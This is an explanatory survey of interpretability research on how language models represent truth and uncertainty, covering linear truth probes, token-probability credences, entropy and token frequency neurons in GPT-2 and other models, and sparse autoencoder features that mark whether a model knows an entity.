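# Representations of Uncertainty and Truth Inside Language Models

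## What is the difference between representing truth and representing uncertainty?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called truth probes, on these activations to tell whether the model has just processed a true or a false statement. A truth probe usually returns a score between 0 (false) and 1 (true), which can look like the model's degree of belief. In newer work, mostly from 2024 onwards, researchers search the same activations for signs of uncertainty.

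Suppose a truth probe returns 0.5 for some statement. At least four different situations could produce that number:

- The evidence is balanced. Economists have argued at length over whether a $15 minimum wage raises unemployment, and a model trained on their writing has absorbed plenty on both sides.
- There is no evidence. No training text bears on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.
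- The statement concerns a chance event. A model could have all the available information about a fair coin, and 0.5 would still be the right number for "the next toss will land heads".
- The probe fails on this input. The activations may mark the statement as plainly true in a way that the probe, trained on other kinds of sentence, does not pick up.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists the minimum-wage claim among statements too debatable to label. The star example comes from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). A user of the probe would want to respond differently to each case. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information could remove it. The uncertainty about the coin comes from real variability, so more information could not remove it, and researchers call it aleatoric.

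*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two-way probes often confidently classify statements as true or false even when the model lacks evidence about them, instead of giving them middling scores. This is one reason to train probes with a third class.

### From text to a probability distribution

Levinstein and Herrmann use the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to show how a model works. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Information also moves between tokens, but only forwards, so the vector for "plays" can draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". In "The earth is round", therefore, only the vector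 at "round", or at the full stop after it, can hold a summary of the whole statement. Truth probes usually take their input from that position, as a vector *h* of several thousand numbers from one chosen layer.

After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

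p_k = exp(x_k) / Σ_i exp(x_i)

Here x_k is the logit of token k. For the baseball phrase, "Angels" should receive a large share. Entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and about 15.6 bits when 50,000 tokens are equally likely.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that entropy is an imperfect measure of a model's doubt because it mixes linguistic with epistemic uncertainty. After "The capital of France is", a model might divide its probability between "Paris" and "the", since the sentence could continue "the city of Paris". This raises the entropy even though the model isn't in doubt about the capital.

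### How a linear truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect statements, label each one true or false, run them all through the model and save *h* for each. They then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The vector *w* is the truth direction.

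Four situations can share one score because the probe returns 0.5 exactly when w·h + b = 0, and the activations that satisfy this equation fill a flat surface with only one dimension fewer than the whole space. Two activations can differ in thousands of ways and both score 0.5, as long as their difference is perpendicular to *w*. If a model represents "no evidence" along one of these perpendicular directions, the probe's score will not reflect it.

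The usual way to fit *w* is logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that if another feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression reduces the interference by tilting *w* away from the truth direction, even though *w* still classifies well. Their alternative, the mass-mean or mean-difference probe, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and needs no optimisation.

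θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score σ(θ·h)

Marks and Tegmark centre the data first, so *b* drops out. Others had already used a difference of this kind to shift a model's activations, but Marks and Tegmark turned it into a probe and studied it systematically.

Marks and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models of three sizes on simple sentences such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting probable text. Among negated sentences about Spanish words, truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.89, because a model assigns high probability to the familiar translation even after "does not mean", where it makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than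 chance on data like that. So the truth direction is more than a plausibility direction, though the researchers acknowledge that with uncontroversial statements they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements whose truth their models were very likely to grasp, and they labeled each one 0 or 1. Their training set doesn't determine what a score in the middle, such as 0.5, should mean, so such a score is an extrapolation.

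The probe itself can fail. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, it correctly classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. This particular problem seems to have eased with better models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to negations on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, but on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

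Probes also fail to transfer in other cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth transfer to the other four, but do poorly on sycophantic lies and on prompts that ask the model to play a dishonest speaker. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements that were less and less like pretraining text and concluded that the separation of true from false relies on superficial resemblance to that text. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth directions from different tasks mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, with transfer only between the better-aligned ones. "Orthogonal" overstates this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine close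 to 0. The probes still failed to transfer, however, so probe failure remains a plausible explanation whenever the input differs much from the training set.

### Credence and token probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) treats credences as mental states that help to explain what an agent does. Credences differ from beliefs about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational*, note that having 99% credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing there is a 99% chance that it is. Someone can have a credence of 0.5 in heads because they are almost certain that the coin is fair. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one number is enough to describe a credence, or whether the weight of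 evidence behind it must also be recorded.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and one proposition can be worded in many ways, so the model's credence in a proposition can't be read directly from its output probabilities. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when they are the same answer.

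Keeling and Street work through the possible repairs with the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" The same output distribution can give different credences depending on the repair. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.06 to "absolutely", 0.14 to "No" and its variants, 0.12 to "probably", and the remaining 0.08 to irrelevant tokens. The credence is 0.50 if it is the probability of "Yes", 0.66 if it is the sum over all the affirmative tokens, and about 0.83 (0.66 / 0.80) if that sum is divided by the total for affirmation and denial.

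Hofweber and colleagues defend the last of these, assent / (assent + dissent). Keeling and Street reject it because it ignores answers like "probably", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such hedged answers on purpose, because whether a hedge matches the credence is a separate question, and counting the hedge towards the credence would prejudge it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address Keeling and Street's other objection, that "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities from the original question. Choosing one wording as the official one is arbitrary, and a belief about Fincher shouldn't depend on that choice.

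Even when an answer has only one wording, the probability a model gives it can differ from the probability that it is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) consider a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. The model's probability for "heads" need not be 0.6. A model that imitates text will match how often writers say "heads", and models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin. A model trained to answer correctly should put all its probability on heads, because that guess is right most often. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability, but Keeling and Street also distrust stated confidence, because the model samples it from a distribution like any other answer.

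A truth probe seems to avoid these difficulties because it takes in the activation for a whole statement and needs no "yes" or "no". But its score may not reflect the model's own opinion of the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man who forecasts share prices from his uncle's tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the nephew reverses every tip and forecasts very well. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle buys shares on his own view. Similarly, training rewards a probe for accurate scores, regardless of what the model does with the information.

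### Information a model contains and information it uses

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations, and it is used if the model's output depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when the experimenters had scattered it through the data as random noise that didn't help with the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some late activations that no longer affected the answer, but they recovered little from some middle-layer activations that changed the answer when swapped.

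Testing whether a model uses a representation therefore requires intervention, and two methods are common. Steering adds a vector to the activations, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component, or fixes it at its average, to see what the model can no longer do. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied ablation to probing by deleting a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the model's main task.

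Marks and Tegmark used their truth directions to steer Llama-2-13B as it labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The mean-difference direction from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

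Steering results can also mislead, however. The mean-difference direction from merely *likely* text tracks truth poorly, yet steering with it still scored 0.70 and 0.54. The researchers suspect that this is because truth and text probability are correlated in the sentences they tested. An effect on the output shows that the model uses a direction, but not what the direction represents.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features, which are interpretable components that sum to approximate the model's activations. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and again by influence on the model's True/False answer. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features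 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. On held-out data, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%. Almost all the flips were from True to False and accuracy did not improve, which suggests that the shared features control the answer without making it more honest.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, raise a more basic doubt about what such directions represent. They suggest that probes for correctness track the total probability the model gives an answer, summed over every way of expressing it. If so, part of what looks like a truth signal is a confidence signal. To test this, they trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On two of the benchmarks, these probes still identified correct answers better than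 a baseline built on the answers' log-probabilities. They trained other probes with correct labels, but on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer, and these did worse than the baseline in all twelve comparisons. Marks and Tegmark's check on likely text does not rule out this explanation, because the probability of a sentence as text differs from the probability a model gives an answer when asked.

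It is an open question whether a model represents uncertainty in neurons, features or directions separate from the truth direction, or only as a middle position along that direction. If it is only a middle position, balanced evidence, missing evidence and chance look the same inside the model, and no better probe will tell them apart. If uncertainty has its own structure, a truth score is one coordinate among several, and anyone who reads it as a credence needs the others to know which of these three a score of 0.5 reflects.

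## How do language models raise and lower the confidence of their next-word predictions?

A few neurons in a language model's last layer, called entropy neurons, raise or lower the model's confidence by sharpening or flattening the next-word distribution, while hardly changing which word ranks first. Other neurons, called token frequency neurons, move the distribution towards or away from the general frequencies of words in text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, and were the first to describe token frequency neurons.

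Katz and Belinkov found entropy neurons in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently in GPT-2 models, named them, and showed that increasing their activation changed the entropy of the output more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. It remained unclear how a neuron could do this.

Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons (3,072 in the smallest GPT-2 model). A neuron computes a number *n*, its activation, from the current residual-stream vector and adds n·w_out to the stream. The vector w_out doesn't change after training, so a neuron always adds to the stream along the same line, and only the amount varies from token to token.

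### Shrinking every logit at once

Two operations turn the final residual-stream vector *h* into logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean *m* of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation *s*. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row u_k for each token *k* in the vocabulary, then produces the logits. Apart from some learned constants, the logit of token *k* is

x_k = u_k · (h − m) / s

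An entropy neuron uses the division by *s*:

1. The neuron becomes active. Because its output weights are large, it adds a long vector to *h*.
2. This vector lies almost wholly in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. The product u_k · w_out is close to zero for every token, so the top half of the fraction barely changes.
3. The residual-stream vector is now longer, so *s* is larger.
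4. The normalisation divides by this larger number, and every logit shrinks by the same factor.
5. The logits are now closer together, and softmax turns them into a flatter distribution.

Suppose there are only three tokens and the neuron doubles *s*, which halves the logits. Entropy here is in nats, the unit natural logarithms give (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
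|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 nats |
| Neuron active | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 nats |

The top token loses nearly a quarter of its probability and the entropy nearly doubles, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Users can get the same effect by raising the "temperature", a chosen number that divides all the logits. Entropy neurons let the model adjust something like its own temperature at every token.

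A neuron would have to add a very long vector to halve the logits. If the stream has length *r* after centring and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length *a*, the new length is √(r² + a²), so the logits are multiplied by r/√(r² + a²). This factor is one half only when *a* is about 1.73*r*. A vector half as long as the stream would shrink the logits by about 11%.

Training can favour such a neuron because it penalises confident errors heavily. The loss on each prediction is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the three-token example, halving the logits flattens the distribution, which raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 when the first token is correct and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 when the third is. If the next token is always one of those two, the flatter distribution has the lower average loss when the third occurs more than about 13% of the time.

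### The directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores

To find entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues began with the weights. For each neuron in the last layer they computed the cosine similarity between w_out and every row of the unembedding matrix, and took the variance across the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w_out) = Var_k [ u_k · w_out / (‖u_k‖ ‖w_out‖) ]

A neuron with high variance promotes some tokens at the expense of others, whereas one with variance near zero adds roughly the same amount to every logit. Adding the same amount has almost no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The researchers identified six neurons with low variance and unusually large output weights. This combination is odd because training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that did nothing useful.

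Stolfo and colleagues then applied a singular value decomposition, W_U = UΣVᵀ. This splits the space of residual-stream vectors into perpendicular directions, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small, and gives each a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. The values dropped sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any influence on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space. All six neurons wrote almost exclusively into it.

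The existence of such a space is surprising because GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions with which to tell 50,257 tokens apart, yet training left about a dozen of them nearly useless for this purpose. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may be one cause. When two versions of a small Pythia model differed only in whether training had used dropout, the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

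The weights show where entropy neurons write, but the explanation also requires that their influence passes through the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating each neuron in two ways, both times fixing its activation at its average over a sample of web text. In one run they let the normalisation respond as usual and recorded the average absolute change in loss, the total effect. In the other they held *s* at its value from before the ablation, so that the neuron could affect the logits only through the unembedding matrix. This gave the direct effect. The share of a neuron's influence that passes through the normalisation is then

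1 − (direct effect / total effect)

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Because this method normally treats *s* as constant, it would have made these neurons look unimportant.

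The same analysis found neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. In those models, most of the effect reaches the logits directly, so the comparison with temperature describes less than half of it.

### How one neuron limits overconfidence

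The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 in layer 11. To see what it does on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to its average whenever it rose higher. Without the extra activation, the model did slightly better on tokens it was already predicting correctly and much worse on some tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model had just processed the token "Mes" and strongly expected "otherapy", to make "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active at that point and kept the loss from rising as far as it otherwise would have. Neuron 3228 in layer 31 of LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

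The researchers studied this hedging most closely on repeated text, which language models can copy using components called induction heads. If the sequence "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. Copying makes a model very confident, sometimes too confident. After "Mr. Smith … Mr.", the next word may well be "Smith", but another name could follow.

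Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from the web and repeated each one immediately. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell, as expected, while neuron 11.2378 became more active. When they clipped the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy, entropy fell further, by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model's predictions much less confident. The effect was smaller on 1,000 web passages that naturally repeated a sequence of six tokens, where removing the neuron's contribution lowered entropy by up to 20%.

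Two of the six neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, lower entropy, since clipping them made the model slightly less certain on repeated text. This can happen if the residual stream already extends along one of the null directions. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction then shortens the stream, and the logits grow. Another neuron, 11.2870, raised entropy mainly over the first few repeated tokens, where it is least certain that "Smith" will follow "Mr." again.

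The researchers also traced the signal that activates neuron 11.2378. During repetition, the neuron's average activation was about 9. It fell to about 4 when they disabled the main induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the text. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, which removes information about the particular word being copied, the activation stayed at about 8. Most of what the neuron picks up from the head therefore seems to be a general signal that copying is under way. Adding this average output during the first copy of a passage had little effect, so the neuron must need other signals as well. The researchers suspect that later layers combine these signals.

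### Token frequency neurons

If a model had no information about the context, its best prediction would be the overall frequency of each token in its training text. "The" would get a high probability and "otherapy" a tiny one. Stolfo and colleagues checked how close a model comes to these frequencies, using a Pythia model with 410 million parameters because its training text is public. They measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

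D(f‖p) = Σ_k f_k log(f_k / p_k)

where f_k is the frequency of token *k* and p_k is the model's probability for it. When the model's output had high entropy, the divergence tended to be low. An uncertain model falls back towards the base rates.

To find neurons that control this, the researchers defined a direction in the space of logits:

v_k = log f_k − (average of log f over all tokens)

Adding a positive multiple of *v* to the logits promotes common tokens and suppresses rare ones. Subtracting it does the reverse. The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the change in loss, then ablated it again but put the logits' component along *v* back to its original value. If *l* stands for the original logits and *l′* for the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

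l̃ = l′ + [(l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²] v

A neuron that works mainly through token frequency should have a much smaller effect after this correction. Several last-layer neurons in the Pythia model showed this drop. In GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the clearest token-frequency neurons.

Neuron 23.417 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model makes the output less confident and brings it closer to the token frequencies. Its output points along *v* in the direction that suppresses common tokens, although one would expect it to promote them. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving back towards the true frequencies means taking probability away from them.

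In an invented example, three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, favouring the most common token too heavily. Subtracting half of *v* from the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.85, 0.11 and 0.05. The divergence from the frequencies falls from 0.31 to 0.18 nats, and the entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.52 nats. If the model had been confidently predicting a rare token, the same subtraction would have made it more confident. The effect of a token frequency neuron on confidence therefore depends on what the model was about to predict, whereas pure logit scaling flattens any distribution.

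On repeated text, neuron 23.417 has the opposite effect and makes the model more confident. It became more active during the second copy of a passage, and clipping it raised the entropy of the model's predictions. Clipping also increased the loss on tokens that were easy for the model to predict and reduced it on hard ones, the reverse of the pattern for neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. Calling 23.417 an "uncertainty neuron" would therefore be a mistake.

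Models also process token frequency outside the last layer, so a study of that layer alone will miss some of this processing. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), later work found frequency-related neurons that are scattered through the network but act together, and found no evidence of a dedicated module.

### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the denominator *s* in the normalisation, they should stop working when *s* is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built models that make this test possible, although their aim was to make GPT-2 models easier to analyse. They replaced each division by *s* with division by a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each change. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the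 originals.

The researchers identified three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating all three in the original model lowered the entropy of its output by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, ablating the same three neurons changed neither. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because the effect disappears without normalisation, the one step the mechanism depends on.

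The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell by nearly 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The lost entropy neurons cannot explain all of this, because ablating the three neurons lowered entropy by little more than 3%. Baroni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from GPT-2 Small. They gave a control copy the same further training but kept its normalisation. Ablating three entropy neurons in this copy lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalisation, but a difference of about 2% in loss remained. Other parts of the model must also help to limit its confidence.

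Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, affected confidence differently than in the smaller models. Their description is hard to interpret because they write that confidence rose "rather than" fell, but they also found a rise in GPT-2 Medium. Still, the reported difference is a reason not to assume that a result from a small GPT-2 model holds for a larger one.

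### Does further training change these neurons?

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and human preferences. This post-training tends to make models overconfident. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether changes in the entropy neurons cause this. To identify these neurons in each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then kept the ten with the lowest logit variance. They compared the neurons selected in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

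In every comparison, at least eight of the ten neurons were the same. The shared neurons also had nearly the same weights, as measured by a ratio that combines output weight size and logit variance. This ratio changed by less than 1% in most comparisons. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

This shows that post-training does not build new entropy neurons or rewire the existing ones. The existing ones may still behave differently, because Du and colleagues compared weights, and a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is, which the earlier layers determine. The GPT-2 experiments show that a neuron's effect can change while its weights look the same. In Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation, the same neurons still had large output weights and low logit variance even though they no longer affected the output. In the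 control copy of GPT-2 Medium, which kept its normalisation, the three neurons also looked the same as before, yet ablating them had a weaker effect than in the original. Post-training could similarly leave the entropy neurons in place but change how often, or how strongly, they become active. Ruling this out would require recording their activations on the same text before and after post-training.

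### Copying from the context or answering from memory

Entropy neurons respond to copying, so they might influence whether a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" comes from the context, "France" comes from stored knowledge, and any other answer counts as neither. For each question, the researchers chose false answers to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it could not have learned them in training.

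They then ablated the entropy neurons and, for comparison, 100 random sets of the same size. In Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, ablating the 12 entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating 99% of the random sets did. Results for GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B were about as clear. The entropy neurons of Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B ranked lower, at around the 92nd and 91st percentiles, which is weak evidence that they differ from other neurons. Most of the changes were towards the answer given in the context. For example, when the prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5 continued with "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" after it.

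But such reversals were rare. Among prompts that Phi-1.5 had answered from stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched to the context, compared with 0.2% under random ablation. Among prompts where its original answer had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% under random ablation. The highest figure Tighidet and colleagues cite for any model is 6.2%, for Llama-3-8B. Entropy neurons seem to suppress copying slightly, but they don't determine whether a model answers from its prompt or from stored knowledge.

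The researchers always took the model's most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which token that is. A neuron that acted only like a temperature setting would therefore have changed no answers, leaving aside the small constants that some models add after normalisation. The changes must come mostly from these neurons promoting some tokens over others, so the experiment does not test the temperature-like mechanism they are named after.

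### When a well-supported answer looks uncertain

Many AI systems retrieve documents and then have a model answer from them. Developers often use the entropy of the answer as a warning sign that the model has made something up. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that the entropies of invented and well-supported answers overlapped heavily on two benchmarks, and they looked for the reason in induction heads and entropy neurons.

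When induction heads were active during a correct answer, ablating the five strongest made the answer less probable and raised the entropy, compared with ablating five random heads. It also made the entropy neurons less active in all three models tested. Ablating the entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. An induction head that copies a correct answer from a document therefore makes that answer more probable but also activates neurons that flatten the distribution. This extends the finding on artificially repeated passages to answering from a document, a common use of language models.

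To correct this, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply the entropy by a number that is small when the induction heads are active. They score the adjusted entropy by how well it ranks invented answers above supported ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions from web searches, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama-2-13B. On news summaries with Llama-2-7B, it stayed at 0.60.

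The improvement is only indirect evidence that entropy neurons were causing the false alarms. The measure of induction-head activity separates invented from supported answers by itself, with scores between 0.67 and 0.73 across four settings, so combining it with entropy could help even if the entropy neurons didn't cause the false alarms. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then becomes a better warning sign.

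### Limits of the evidence

The largest model in these studies has 13 billion parameters, and the most detailed results, including all of the analysis of neuron 11.2378, come from a GPT-2 model with 124 million. Leading models in 2026 are far larger and receive much more post-training. The mechanism could exist in them too, since they still normalise the residual stream before computing logits, but its strength varies a good deal even among small models.

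The studies also differ in which neurons they count.

| Study | How the researchers chose entropy neurons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Large output weights and low logit variance | 6 in GPT-2 Small |
| Baroni and colleagues | Highest ratio of output weights to logit variance | 3 in GPT-2 Medium |
| Du and colleagues | Lowest logit variance among the quarter with the largest output weights | 10 per model |
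| Tighidet and colleagues | Low logit variance and output mostly in the effective null space | 12 in Phi-1.5 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | Lowest logit variance | 15 or 30 per model |

The choice of selection rule can affect which neurons are identified as entropy neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that neurons writing into the effective null space have smaller output weights than other neurons in Llama-3-8B, but larger ones in GPT-2. Du and colleagues studied the closely related Llama-3.1-8B using a rule that first discards the three quarters of neurons with the smallest output weights, so they may have left out some of the neurons most relevant to their question. It is safer to think of entropy neurons as one end of a continuum than as a distinct type of component.

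Even where the mechanism is clear, it adjusts confidence in the next token, not in whether a statement is true. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise definition of confidence and used entropy and the distance from token frequencies as rough stand-ins. Neuron 11.2378 flattens the distribution when text repeats, and the passages in the experiment were arbitrary web text, some of it presumably false. The neuron's activity tracks how risky it is to keep copying, which helps predict text but differs from doubt about what the text asserts.

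Entropy neurons also act at the wrong time to explain what truth probes detect. Suppose a model processes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". At the word "in", the next-token distribution relates to where Curie was born, so an entropy neuron active there could reflect uncertainty about the city. At "Warsaw", where researchers usually apply a truth probe, the model is predicting what comes after the statement, perhaps a full stop or "in 1867". An entropy neuron active at this point adjusts the model's confidence about punctuation or the next phrase. A probe on a middle layer also takes its input before last-layer neurons have acted.

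## Do models keep track of which people, places and works they know about?

The language models that researchers have examined do keep track of this. Once a model has processed a name, its activations differ depending on whether it can recall facts about that person, place or work. This signal appears in the middle layers and concerns the subject of the sentence, whereas entropy neurons act in the last layer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found the signal using sparse autoencoders and showed that it affects whether a chat model answers a question or declines.

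### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network designed to undo this sharing. Researchers train it on a language model's activations without changing the language model.

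The autoencoder converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

Each number is the activation of one feature. W_enc and b_enc are learned, and the JumpReLU function sets any number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b_dec + Σ_j a_j(x) d_j

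Here d_j is the direction of feature *j* and b_dec is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

where SAE(x) is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ, so training favours descriptions that use few features.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one represents from the text that activates it most or from the effect of steering with it. Because the rebuilt vector is a sum, raising feature *j* by α is the same as steering with d_j at strength α.

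### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the public database Wikidata. They prompted two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to complete facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model can guess some facts correctly, and that it may have learned facts they didn't ask about.

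They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, using a public collection of autoencoders that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Suppose a feature is active on a share f_known of the known entities and f_unknown of the unknown ones. Its separation scores are

s_known = f_known − f_unknown and s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would have an s_known of 0.85. To find features that work for names in general, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since these are unlikely to be specific to names.

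In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers. The best feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the best one for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B has features of both kinds, also mostly in its middle layers.

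As a further check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active on these titles far more often than the known-entity features were.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs that activate the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| New songs that activate the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

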